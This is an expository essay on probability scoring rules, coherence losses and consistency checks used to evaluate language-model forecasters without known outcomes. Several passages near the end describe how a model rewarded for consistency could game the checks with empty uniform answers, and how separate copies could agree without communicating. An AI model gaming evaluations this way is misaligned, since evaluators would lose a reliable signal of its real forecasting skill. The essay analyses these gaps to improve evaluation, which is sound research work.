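The 10 cents is a poor measure of incoherence, because a bettor who can trade at fixed prices can repeat the trick and win as much as he likes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with a hypothetical market whose prices move as people trade. The paper's aim is to evaluate language models' forecasts before the outcomes are known. The forecaster's reports are the opening prices. A trader who moves the price of a question from f to p gains ln p − ln f if the answer is yes, and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − f) if it is no, which is the difference between the logarithmic scores of p and f. The arbitrage loss is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee.

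For an event and its negation, the loss has a simple formula. Suppose the trader moves the price of rain from a to p and the price of no rain from b to 1 − p. His total profit is

2 ln p − ln(a(1 − b)) if it rains

2 ln(1 − p) − ln((1 − a)b) if it stays dry

Raising p increases his profit in the rain and reduces it in dry weather, so his guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. That happens when p is proportional to √(a(1 − b)) and 1 − p is proportional to √((1 − a)b). Putting this p back into either line gives

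V(a, b) = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the two square roots is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if a + b = 1. The loss is therefore zero for coherent reports and positive for all others.

Both losses are zero for the same coherent reports, but they penalize incoherent reports differently. The pairs (0.5, 0.6), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.89, 0.01) each have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, so each has a squared distance of 0.005. Their arbitrage losses are about 0.010, 0.0135 and 0.057. Paleka and colleagues wanted a measure that penalizes incoherence more heavily near 0 and 1, where a small difference in probability can mean a large difference in odds. They count a check as failed if the loss is 0.01 or more, which is roughly the loss for 0.5 and 0.6. They apply this threshold to ten kinds of logical relation, and for some of these relations the loss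 correlates with the accuracy of the models they tested.

### A forecaster who is nearly right

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.8. One forecaster reports 0.8 for rain and 0.3 for no rain. She is exactly right about rain and slightly wrong about the other question. The formula gives

V(0.8, 0.3) = −2 ln(√0.56 + √0.06) ≈ 0.0135

so she fails the check. A trader can secure this profit by moving the prices to about 0.753 and 0.247. If it rains, he loses 0.060 on the first question and gains 0.074 on the second. If it stays dry, he gains 0.209 and loses 0.196.

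Another forecaster, who knows nothing about the weather, reports 0.5 for both questions, and her loss is zero. A trader who knew that the chance of rain was 0.8 could make money from her on average by raising the price of rain, but the arbitrage loss counts only the profit available to someone without information about the weather.

The table compares these reports with some others. Each penalty in the last three columns is the sum of the squared errors on the two questions, so lower is better.

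| Reports for rain and no rain | Squared distance | Arbitrage loss | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.0135 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.60 |

The two coherence losses penalize only one report. Its expected penalty is 0.33, lower than the 0.50 for the forecaster who knows nothing and the 1.60 for the one who is certain of a dry day.

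Each forecaster's expected penalty is an unavoidable 0.32 plus the squared distance from the report to the point (0.8, 0.2). For the nearly right forecaster, the squared distance is 0.01, half from being off the line of coherent reports and half from being in the wrong place along it. For the forecaster who reports 0.5 twice, it is 0.18, all of it along the line. A coherence loss measures only the distance off the line, so it favors the forecaster who reports 0.5 twice.

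### Symmetry and the uniform assignment

The uniform assignment remains among the best-scoring assignments under a large class of terms that a scorer might add to a coherence loss to break the tie.

Suppose exactly one of n possibilities will happen, and L is a loss computed from the forecaster's n reports. Assume that:

1. L is convex, so the loss for an average of several reports is never more than the average of their losses.
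2. L treats the possibilities alike, so swapping the numbers among them leaves the loss unchanged.
3. Some coherent report has the lowest possible loss.

Consider every reordering of the numbers in the coherent report from condition 3. By condition 2, all these reorderings have the same loss, which is the lowest possible. Averaging them gives each possibility the mean of the n numbers, because each possibility receives each number equally often. The numbers add up to 1, so the mean is 1/n. The average report is therefore the uniform assignment, and by condition 1 its loss is no higher than the minimum.

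For example, suppose that reports of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three horses in a race have the lowest loss. The same three numbers in any other order have the same loss, and the average of the six orders gives each horse one third. If the loss is strictly convex, averaging different reports with equal loss lowers the loss, so only the uniform assignment can have the lowest loss.

Both losses in the rain example satisfy the conditions. Squared distance to a straight line is convex. In the arbitrage formula, each square root is the geometric mean of two quantities, so it is concave, and minus the logarithm of a sum of concave terms is convex. Swapping a and b leaves both losses unchanged.

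A scorer can avoid the result by dropping one of its conditions, but that doesn't make the forecaster honest. The earlier penalty for distance from 0.3 treats rain and no rain differently, but the scorer had to get the 0.3 from somewhere else. A reward for confidence drops the convexity condition, but if it is still symmetric, 0.9 for rain scores the same as 0.9 for no rain.

The uniform assignment depends on how the scorer lists the possibilities. If the list is "rain" and "no rain", it gives rain a probability of one half. If the list is "light rain", "heavy rain" and "no rain", it gives rain two thirds. Both assignments are coherent, so both have zero loss. Reporting 0.5 for every question is a different policy and can be incoherent. For example, if three horses in a race are each given a 0.5 chance of winning, the probabilities add up to 1.5. To get a perfect coherence score, a forecaster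 has to work out how the questions are logically related, but she doesn't have to know which outcomes are likely.

A very cautious forecaster may choose the uniform assignment even when the score depends on the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a theorem that Richard Pettigrew proved in 2016 about people who care only about their worst possible score. Under any strictly proper score that treats the possibilities alike, they will choose the uniform assignment. In the rain example, reporting 0.5 twice guarantees a penalty of 0.5, and every other report risks a higher one. Few people are this cautious. Someone who was would choose a certain £2 over a bet that would pay £1 at worst and might pay £1,000,000.

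The choice of questions can matter even more than the list of possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a problem that Jennifer Carr raised in 2015 about comparing people who have opinions on different questions. If the measure is the average squared error per question, someone gets a perfect score by assigning probability 1 to a tautology, such as "it will either rain or not rain", and having no other opinions. That report is coherent and accurate, but it is useless because it gives no information about the weather.

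### Accuracy dominance

Coherence has one connection with accuracy. In the table, 0.75 and 0.25 have a lower penalty than 0.8 and 0.3 whether it rains or stays dry. The first report therefore dominates the second, meaning that it has a lower penalty in every possible world. The dominance theorem states that every incoherent report has at least one coherent report that dominates it, and that no report dominates a coherent one.

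De Finetti proved this for squared error. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used a theorem of this kind to argue that rational beliefs must be coherent. His argument relies only on the aim of accurate beliefs, unlike the Dutch book argument, which relies on the risk of losing money. Predd and colleagues (2009) proved the theorem for every continuous, strictly proper score that is a sum of scores on the individual questions. Later proofs drop the requirement that the score be a sum, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines how far one can weaken the other conditions.

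For squared error, the proof is geometric. Let f be an incoherent report, g the nearest coherent point, and v the corner for any possible world. Because the coherent set is convex, the lines from g to f and from g to v meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from f to v is then at least the sum of the squared distances from f to g and from g to v. A report's penalty in a world is its squared distance from v, so moving from f to g lowers the penalty in every world by at least the squared distance between f and g, which is 0.005 in the rain example.

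For other strictly proper scores, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with the gap between the curve of honest expected scores and one of its tangents. The arbitrage loss measures the same kind of improvement using the logarithmic score. A trader who is certain to profit has found coherent prices that score better than the forecaster's reports in every world.

The other half of the theorem follows from strict propriety. Suppose f is coherent and some other report g does at least as well in every world. Then g does at least as well on average under the distribution f, which strict propriety rules out. So for any two different coherent reports, each does better than the other in some possible world. A report of 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for dry scores better than 0.5 for each if it rains, and worse if it stays dry, so a scorer needs information about the weather to prefer one of them.

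### Which coherent report?

The theorem guarantees that a forecaster with incoherent reports can do better, but the coherent reports that dominate hers are close to her original ones. In the rain example, the coherent reports that dominate 0.8 and 0.3 under squared error give rain a probability between about 0.745 and 0.752. The true chance, 0.8, is outside this range. If it stays dry, the penalty is 1.28 for reports of 0.8 and 0.2 but only 1.13 for her original reports, so the best available report does not dominate hers.

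Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson turned this feature into an objection to the accuracy argument in 2012. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. She correctly gives heads 0.7 but gives tails 0.6. Every report that dominates hers under squared error gives heads a probability between about 0.53 and 0.57. The nearest coherent report, 0.55 and 0.45, would lower her expected penalty from 0.51 to 0.465. Keeping heads at 0.7 and correcting tails to 0.3 would lower it further, to 0.42. She can see that this is the better repair because she knows the chance of heads, but someone who saw only her two numbers couldn't tell which one was wrong.

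An incoherent report usually has many dominators, and they can differ a lot. Predd and colleagues consider two events, the second of which must happen if the first does, such as heavy rain and rain of any kind. Reports of 0.95 for heavy rain and 0.55 for any rain are incoherent. The pair 0.6 and 0.9 dominates them, and so does 0.75 and 0.75, the nearest coherent pair. The first pair does better than the second if there is light rain and worse if there is heavy rain.

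The choice of score matters too. For reports of 0.8 and 0.3, the recommended probability of rain is 0.75 under squared distance and 0.753 under the arbitrage loss. That difference is trivial, but it might matter in other cases. Aaron Bronfman has objected that a report that dominates under one reasonable score may risk a very bad result under another. Someone who doesn't know which score is right could then have a reason to keep her incoherent beliefs.

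Even the guaranteed improvement applies only to the total over all the questions. If it rains, moving from 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.75 and 0.25 improves the forecast for no rain slightly more than it worsens the forecast for rain. Paleka and colleagues tried this kind of repair on the language model GPT-4o mini. Their program asked the model several related questions, found the prices that would maximize a trader's guaranteed profit, and returned the new price for the original question. The repaired forecasts were more consistent on the kind of check the program used, but not reliably more accurate.

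The same geometry shows how knowledge of the world can narrow the choice. Pettigrew and Michael Nielsen proved versions of the dominance theorem in which the possible chances replace the possible worlds. Suppose the forecaster knows that the chance of rain is either 0.7 or 0.9. Her coherent reports should then give rain a probability between these two numbers. A report of 0.5 is ruled out because 0.7 has a lower expected penalty under both chances (0.42 against 0.50 if the chance is 0.7, and 0.26 against 0.50 if it is 0.9).

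All these results assume that her report doesn't affect the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mind reader who controls whether some event happens. If she gives the event 0.8 and its negation 0.1, he makes it happen. If she has any other beliefs, he makes it happen when she gives it 0.5 or less and prevents it when she gives it more. Her penalty is then 0.05 if she believes 0.8 and 0.1, and at least 0.25 if she believes anything else. The coherent reports that dominate 0.8 and 0.1 would still have a lower penalty in either outcome, but if she switched to one of them, he would prevent the event. Real forecasts can have a milder effect on outcomes, as when a published warning of a bank run helps to start one.

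### Norton's objection and the reply

The philosopher John Norton thinks Joyce's argument is circular. He accepts that strictly proper scores are a good way to elicit beliefs from people whose beliefs are already probabilities. But he objects to using them to prove that beliefs must be probabilities, because the choice of score determines the result.

*Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* (Norton, 2017) replaces the square in the penalty with another power. With three or more exclusive outcomes, the theorem fails even for an exponent of 1.99 or 2.01, although the new penalty still falls as the report for the true outcome rises. The results get stranger as the exponent moves further from 2. With 28 outcomes and fourth powers, reporting a probability of 1/4 for each outcome gives a penalty of about 0.42 whichever outcome occurs, even though those probabilities add up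 to 7. Reporting 1/28 for each gives a penalty of about 0.86.

Absolute error also fails. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen. Reporting zero for each gives a total penalty of 1 whichever outcome occurs, while reporting one third for each gives 4/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* uses this case to criticize an earlier defence of squared error, which gave no reason to prefer that measure of distance to absolute error.

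Norton also argues that strictly proper scores favour probabilities even when someone's real degrees of belief are not probabilities. Suppose a person's confidence in rain is 0.8 and her confidence in no rain is 0.3, and she uses these numbers as weights to work out her best report. Under any strictly proper score, her best report is about 0.73 and 0.27, which she gets by dividing both numbers by their sum, 1.1. Norton describes this as rewarding her for lying about her beliefs.

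Defenders of the accuracy argument reply that there are independent reasons to require strict propriety. Joyce argued in 2009 that any coherent set of probabilities could be the right one for somebody to hold. For example, a person who knows that a die is fair should give each face a probability of one sixth. A good measure of accuracy should not lead her to expect other probabilities to be more accurate than those her evidence supports. If this holds for every coherent set, the measure must be strictly proper.

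Robbie Williams and Pettigrew start instead from Frank Ramsey's 1926 remark that if someone has the same degree of belief that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, it is best for that degree to equal the proportion that are. Suppose a person must give the same probability to three statements, two of which are true. The most accurate number should be two thirds. It is two thirds under squared error, but about 0.56 under fourth powers of the error and 1 under absolute error. Williams and Pettigrew show that a continuous measure that adds up over statements always passes this test if and only if it is strictly proper. The test therefore excludes Norton's alternatives without reference to coherence.

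This defence of strict propriety seems a good answer to the charge that the choice of score is arbitrary, but it still relies on adding up the errors, which the dominance theorem no longer requires. Norton points out that adding is not neutral either. Five errors of 0.1 count the same as four errors of 0.01 and one of 0.46, though someone could reasonably think one of these records is worse.

Norton replied that Joyce privileges probabilities over other degrees of belief. Joyce requires that a person with coherent beliefs expect them to be the most accurate, but he doesn't require the same for incoherent beliefs. Norton thought it unclear how to state such a requirement, because the usual formula for an expected score doesn't make sense if the weights don't add up to 1.

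*The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* (Pruss, 2023) gives a formula that lets someone with certain incoherent beliefs put a value on a gamble. The formula never ranks one gamble above another that pays more in every world. It applies to beliefs that give probability 0 to impossible events and 1 to certain ones, and that never give an event a higher probability than another event that includes it. Someone who thinks some of these incoherent sets of beliefs are rational can therefore demand that a person who holds any one of them rate it as the most accurate, just as Joyce demands for coherent beliefs.

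The two sides' demands are incompatible. If a coherent report dominates the beliefs of someone with incoherent beliefs, it scores better in every world, so by her own way of valuing gambles she must prefer it to her own beliefs. She can therefore reject the conditions behind the dominance theorem for the same reason that Joyce accepts strict propriety. Pruss concludes that accuracy arguments give some evidence that rational beliefs must be coherent, "but not very much".

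## Whether more consistency checks exclude empty answers

A forecaster who knows nothing can easily pass a single consistency check. If she answers 50 per cent to every question, her probabilities for an event and its negation always add up to 1. But a scorer can also ask about combinations of events, conditional probabilities and paraphrases, and each new check may exclude answers that passed the earlier ones. A forecaster with a detailed picture of the world could pass every check by reading her answers off that picture, while one without it might eventually contradict herself. If so, a large enough set of checks would reward knowledge in practice, even though all coherent reports score the same in theory.

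### What a failed check proves

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes such checks for AI systems whose answers people can't grade, either because the system is better than any human or because nobody knows the answer yet. If the right answers to several questions must satisfy some relation and the system's answers don't, at least one of its answers is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

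Their main example is Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 0.6 per cent of 200,000 random positions of this kind, the ratings differed by more than 0.25. In a position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning but recommended a blunder, after which it put the chance at zero.

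Passing consistency checks proves much less than failing them. A program that called every position a draw would pass all the chess checks, because its rating would never change. In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions about 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but then granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. A program that refused bail to everyone would never be inconsistent in this way.

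Empty answers can also pass consistency checks in forecasting. GPT-4 seriously violated Bayes' rule on 59 per cent of the question sets that tested it, while a forecaster who answered 0.5 to every question would never have violated it. Another check used quantities that can only grow, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. Anyone could pass it by giving the year itself as the answer, such as 2,025 for 2025. Fluri and colleagues themselves warn that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs".

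### Ten checks and two empty answers

Paleka and colleagues extended this work to ten checks on probabilities. They concede that answering 50 per cent to every question passes at least three of them, but they expect passing a variety of checks to be "difficult without a consistent world model".

The table tests this idea on two forecasters who know nothing about the world. The first answers 0.5 to every question. The second treats each basic question as the toss of a separate fair coin and calculates her answers to the compound questions from that. She gives 0.25 to "both P and Q", 0.75 to "P or Q or both", and 0.5 to "Q given P". The last two columns are calculated from the ten published conditions, and the paper does not report them.

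| Check | Condition | 0.5 for everything | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | P and not-P add up to 1 | passes | passes |
| PARAPHRASE | two wordings of a question get the same answer | passes | passes |
| CONSEQUENCE | if P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | passes | passes |
| ANDOR | P plus Q equals "both" plus "either" | passes: 1 = 0.5 + 0.5 | passes: 1 = 0.25 + 0.75 |
| AND | "both" is no likelier than P or Q, and at least P + Q − 1 | passes | passes |
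| OR | "either" is at least as likely as P or Q, and at most P + Q | passes | passes |
| BUT | "either" equals P plus "Q but not P" | fails: 0.5 and 1 | passes: 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25 |
| COND | P times "Q given P" equals "both" | fails: 0.25 and 0.5 | passes: 0.25 = 0.25 |
| CONDCOND | P times "Q given P" times "R given both" equals "all three" | fails: 0.125 and 0.5 | passes: 0.125 = 0.125 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | P equals the average of "P given Q" and "P given not-Q", weighted by the chances of Q and not-Q | passes | passes |

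The first forecaster passes seven checks and fails three, so more checks do exclude her answer. Her arbitrage loss, the profit a trader could guarantee against her, is about 0.17 on BUT, 0.07 on COND, 0.19 on CONDCOND and zero on the other seven. But her average loss, about 0.042, is lower than the 0.06 of OpenAI's o1-mini, which Paleka and colleagues describe as one of the best reasoning models of the time.

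The second forecaster passes all ten checks with no loss. She must understand words like "and", "not" and "given", but she doesn't need to know anything about the events. Language models can probably manage this much logic. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested handle mutually exclusive and nested prediction markets correctly.

The coins don't have to be fair. If the basic questions are logically unrelated, she can pick a random number for each and multiply as though the events were independent. With 0.9 for P and 0.2 for Q, she reports 0.18 for "both" and 0.92 for "either", and passes again. She could also answer 0 to every basic question and work out the rest from that. She can answer the basic questions however she likes, because the checks only require her answers to the compound questions to be consistent with them.

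### When the basic questions are related

Separate coins can give incoherent answers when the basic questions are logically related. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a football team that wins the World Cup must have survived the group stage. Giving each event 0.5 satisfies CONSEQUENCE. But the coin rule gives 0.25 to "the team survives the group stage and wins the Cup", which is the same event as winning the Cup. A scorer who treated the two as paraphrases would detect the inconsistency.

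She can avoid this by listing the possibilities that the relations allow and giving each the same probability. The team can go out in the group stage, survive it without winning the Cup, or win the Cup. Each has probability one third, so the probability of surviving the group stage is two thirds, and the probability of winning the Cup is one third under either description. This is the uniform assignment, and the fair-coin rule is the special case in which every combination of answers is possible. She has to know how the tournament works, but not how good the team is.

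Applying the rule to many questions could take a lot of computation. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions have more than a million combinations of answers, and counting the combinations that make a complicated compound question true may be slow. But a well-informed forecaster has the same problem, and she also has to judge how likely each combination is.

No further consistency check can catch someone who follows the uniform rule correctly. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews recommends replacing selected checks with a single calculation that covers all the laws of probability. He explains that a set of answers that passes this test can't fail any other test of whether those same answers are coherent. But he warns that "Coherence is not enough", because the probabilities behind coherent answers could be arbitrary. Adding checks can at most narrow the passing answers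 down to the coherent ones, and the uniform assignment is one of them.

### What the checks measured in practice

We can still learn something about today's forecasters from their consistency. Paleka and colleagues tested fifteen forecasters built from eight language models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Some of the forecasters were instructed to reason before answering. The test used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 questions that a language model had generated from news articles. All the questions had been resolved by September 2024, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, where lower is better.

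Averaged over the ten checks, the correlation between arbitrage loss and Brier penalty was 0.62 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. More consistent forecasters therefore tended to be more accurate. COND had the highest correlation on the forecasting-site questions, at 0.92, and a correlation of 0.71 on the news questions. NEGATION had a correlation of 0.60 on the first set but −0.36 on the second, where the forecasters that did worse on this check tended to be more accurate.

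On the news questions, the three checks with the highest correlations were BUT, COND and CONDCOND, which are also the three that a forecaster fails by answering 0.5 to every question. This may be because weaker models give middling answers to compound questions without working out how the parts combine. If so, these checks partly measure skill in handling probabilities. That skill is useful in forecasting, but the fair-coin rule requires it too.

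With only about a dozen forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly zero to 0.8. Several of the forecasters also share the same underlying model. The researchers say they can't guarantee the pattern will hold for future systems, and that part of it exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Errors on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, correlated with the Brier penalty at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets, not far below the figures for average consistency.

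They also excluded any forecaster with a Brier penalty above 0.25, the penalty for answering 0.5 to every question. This was a cautious choice, because they expected such poor forecasters to make the correlation look stronger. A fair-coin forecaster would have been the most consistent in the study, but its penalty of exactly 0.25 on the basic questions would have made it no more accurate than the worst forecaster allowed.

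### Making forecasts more consistent

If inconsistency causes inaccuracy, removing it should improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, their program for making GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent, and ran it for up to four rounds. Four nested rounds with all ten checks would have cost about $2,500 per question, so they tried only a few combinations. The table shows the results on the news questions after four rounds.

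| Check used for the repair | Loss on that check, before and after | Average loss on all ten | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| NEGATION | 0.036, 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.013, 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| NEGATION and PARAPHRASE | 0.036, 0.003 and 0.013, 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.015, 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every repair greatly reduced the loss on the check it used, but two of the four made the forecasts less accurate. Repairing NEGATION also made the model much less consistent on another check, COND, where the loss rose from 0.062 to 0.131. Repairing EXPEVIDENCE gave the best results, perhaps because it brings in other events that might be relevant to the question.

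Fluri and colleagues had a similar result when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Serious violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent on the negation check but rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent on the paraphrase check. They had hoped that improvement on some checks would lead to improvement on others, since nobody can train or test a model on all of them.

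Later work also tried the reverse, training a model for accuracy and then measuring its consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on about 52,000 questions from news reports, with rewards based on the actual outcomes. They gave no reward for consistency, but the model's average arbitrage loss on the ten checks fell by 15 per cent. The loss on AND fell by 75 per cent, although the loss on NEGATION rose by 46 per cent. Training for accuracy can thus make a forecaster more consistent overall, which may explain some of the correlation, but it doesn't follow that making a forecaster more consistent improves its accuracy.

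The clearest comparison comes from Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They took 1,587 questions and generated about six related ones for each, such as its negation and stricter or looser versions. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, forecast each question separately. The researchers then tried several ways of reconciling the answers:

| Method | Change in Brier penalty on the original questions |
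|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent ones | −2.8% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make them consistent | +4.0% |
| Train a smaller model on past outcomes, with a penalty for inconsistency | −9.3% |
| The same training without that penalty | −9.7% |
| The same training with the penalty, but without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% |

The first two methods removed every violation of the rules tested, but the second made the forecasts less accurate than the original, inconsistent ones. The first method is guaranteed only to lower the total penalty over each group of related questions.

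The penalty for inconsistency made the trained model's forecasts more consistent. Violations of the rule that the probabilities of exclusive possibilities must add up to 1 fell by 86 per cent with the penalty and 52 per cent without it. But the difference in accuracy between the two versions could easily be due to chance. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on seeing the reasoning behind the original forecasts, which contained evidence about the events.

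### From a correlation to an incentive

In the correlation study, Paleka and colleagues asked language models for their best estimates and did not reward consistency. Under those conditions, a contradiction is often a sign of confusion, and a confused forecaster is likely to be inaccurate too. Someone choosing between such forecasters before any outcomes are known could reasonably prefer the more consistent one. The researchers released 3,000 checks for this kind of comparison, on questions that resolve by 2028.

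Rewarding consistency gives forecasters a reason to look for the easiest way to pass. A forecaster who follows the fair-coin rule has nothing to remember, because the wording of each question determines her answer. Separate copies of a language model could therefore follow the rule and agree without communicating. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might help to detect lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This may be right for a witness who has to invent and remember details, but not for a forecaster who follows the fair-coin rule.

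Honest answers can be harder to keep consistent than empty ones. A forecaster who researches each question separately may find different evidence each time and reach slightly different conclusions. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about an event and its negation separately, the sum of the two probabilities typically differed from 1 by about 0.2.

Paleka and colleagues recognize that a model trained for consistency could learn to exploit the measure. They suggest having an adversary look for checks that the model will fail, and keeping some of the benchmark questions secret. These precautions would work against a model that had memorized answers or learned to pass only certain kinds of check, but not against one that applied the uniform rule correctly, because its answers would be coherent whatever questions it was asked.

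## Adding a bonus for confidence or a penalty for hedging

Consistency checks accept a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.5 to its negation. An obvious repair is a bonus that grows as a report moves away from 0.5, or equivalently a penalty for staying close to it. A scorer might add this bonus to a rule that uses outcomes, such as the Brier score, to discourage hedging, or to a coherence loss when there are no outcomes at all.

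### Sharp forecasts and calibrated forecasts

A bonus for confidence rewards sharpness, which anyone can measure from the reports alone, but not calibration, which depends on the outcomes. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days, and three forecasters state a probability of rain each morning. Ann always reports 0.5. Ben and Cara both report 0.9 on half the days and 0.1 on the others, but Ben chooses the days by studying the weather charts and Cara by shuffling cards.

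| Forecaster | Rainy days after a report of 0.9 | Rainy days after a report of 0.1 | Average of (r − 1/2)² | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | – | – | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Cara | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Ann is calibrated but not sharp. Gneiting and Raftery note that the same is usually true of forecasts taken from the historical record. Ben is calibrated and sharp, while Cara is just as sharp but badly calibrated. Someone who saw only the reports could not tell Ben from Cara.

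Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. The Brier score already rewards Ben for being sharper than Ann, because his sharpness comes from knowing something about the weather. A confidence bonus would reward Cara as much as Ben.

### What a bonus does to honest reports

Suppose the scorer adds k(r − 1/2)² to the Brier score, where k is a number he chooses. The forecaster's expected score becomes

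E(r, p) = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p) + k(r − 1/2)²

Its slope in r is −2(r − p) + 2k(r − 1/2). If k is below 1, the expected score has a single peak where this slope is zero, at

r = (p − k/2)/(1 − k)

If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, her best report is 0 or 1. An equivalent formula is r − 1/2 = (p − 1/2)/(1 − k), so the bonus multiplies the distance between her report and one half by 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.5 the distance doubles, so someone who believes 0.7 reports 0.9, which raises her expected score from −0.19 to −0.17. Anyone who believes 0.75 or more reports 1.

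At k = 1 the squares cancel. The forecaster then gets r − 3/4 if it rains and (1 − r) − 3/4 if it doesn't, which is the linear score minus a constant, so she does best by reporting 0 or 1. Above k = 1 the expected score curves upwards, so the best report is still 0 or 1, even for someone who believes exactly 0.5, for whom both reports have the same expected score.

A negative k gives a bonus for hedging and pulls reports towards one half. The table lists the best reports for four values of k.

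| Belief | k = −1 | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

A scorer who knows k can undo some of this. If k = 0.5 and the forecaster has worked out her best report, he can convert a 0.9 back into a 0.7. But he could get the 0.7 directly, and still reward well-founded confidence more strongly, by doubling the Brier score, which keeps it strictly proper. With the bonus, the forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 receives 0.07 if it rains and −0.73 if it doesn't. She would receive the same for an honest report under twice the Brier score plus 0.25, and this holds for every belief between 0.25 and 0.75. The bonus also loses information that doubling would keep, because people who believe 0.76 and 0.99 both report 1.

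### Why no other bonus works

The problem extends beyond the squared bonus. Let S be a proper score and c(r) any term that depends only on the report. If S + c is also proper, c must have the same value for every report strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof is short if S and c are smooth. Under S alone, the expected score peaks at the honest report p, so its slope there is zero. Adding c changes that slope to c′(p). If S + c is proper, the expected score still peaks at p, so c′(p) = 0. This holds for every belief p between 0 and 1, so c is constant.

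The theorem applies even to small bonuses, because a small exaggeration barely worsens the expected score. Under the Brier score, exaggerating by 0.01 worsens the expected score by 0.0001, so a bonus that rises by only 0.0002 over that distance makes the exaggeration worthwhile.

The convex curves from the characterization theorem give a proof that doesn't need smoothness. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster under S. Under S + c it is H(p) = G(p) + c(p), and if both scores are proper, both curves are convex. For a fixed report r, the expected score under S is a straight line in p whose slope is the forecaster's stake, g(r) = S(r, 1) − S(r, 0). Adding c(r) to both payments shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. The curves G and H therefore have tangents with the same slope g(r) at every r.

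Take two reports q < r. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the tangent to H at r and the tangent to G at q give

H(r) − H(q) ≤ g(r)(r − q)

G(r) − G(q) ≥ g(q)(r − q)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

c(r) − c(q) ≤ (g(r) − g(q))(r − q)

Exchanging G and H gives the same bound for c(q) − c(r). If we divide the interval from q to r into n equal steps and apply the bound to each, the changes in g add up to g(r) − g(q), so c changes by at most (g(r) − g(q))(r − q)/n in total. Since n can be as large as we like, c(q) must equal c(r).

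The theorem doesn't cover reports of exactly 0 or 1, and some scores allow a bonus there. The logarithmic score stays strictly proper if a scorer adds a bonus of 10 for a report of exactly 1, because anyone with any doubt about rain would still have an expected score of minus infinity from reporting 1. The Brier score allows no such bonus, because someone whose belief is close enough to 1 would lose less by reporting 1 than the bonus would add.

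With more than two possibilities, the same argument applies along the straight line between any two coherent reports that give every possibility some probability, so the term c must be the same for all such reports. If c were higher for a report of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on three horses than for one third each, some honest forecaster would have a reason to misreport.

Adding a term that depends only on the outcome doesn't change which report maximizes the forecaster's expected score. If the scorer pays an extra dollar whenever it rains, her expected score rises by p dollars whatever she reports. For the same reason, a scorer can safely subtract a reference forecast's score from hers. Skill scores generally become improper because they also divide by a quantity that depends on the outcome.

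Adding a coherence loss is harmless too, for a forecaster whose beliefs are coherent, because it lowers the score only of incoherent reports.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

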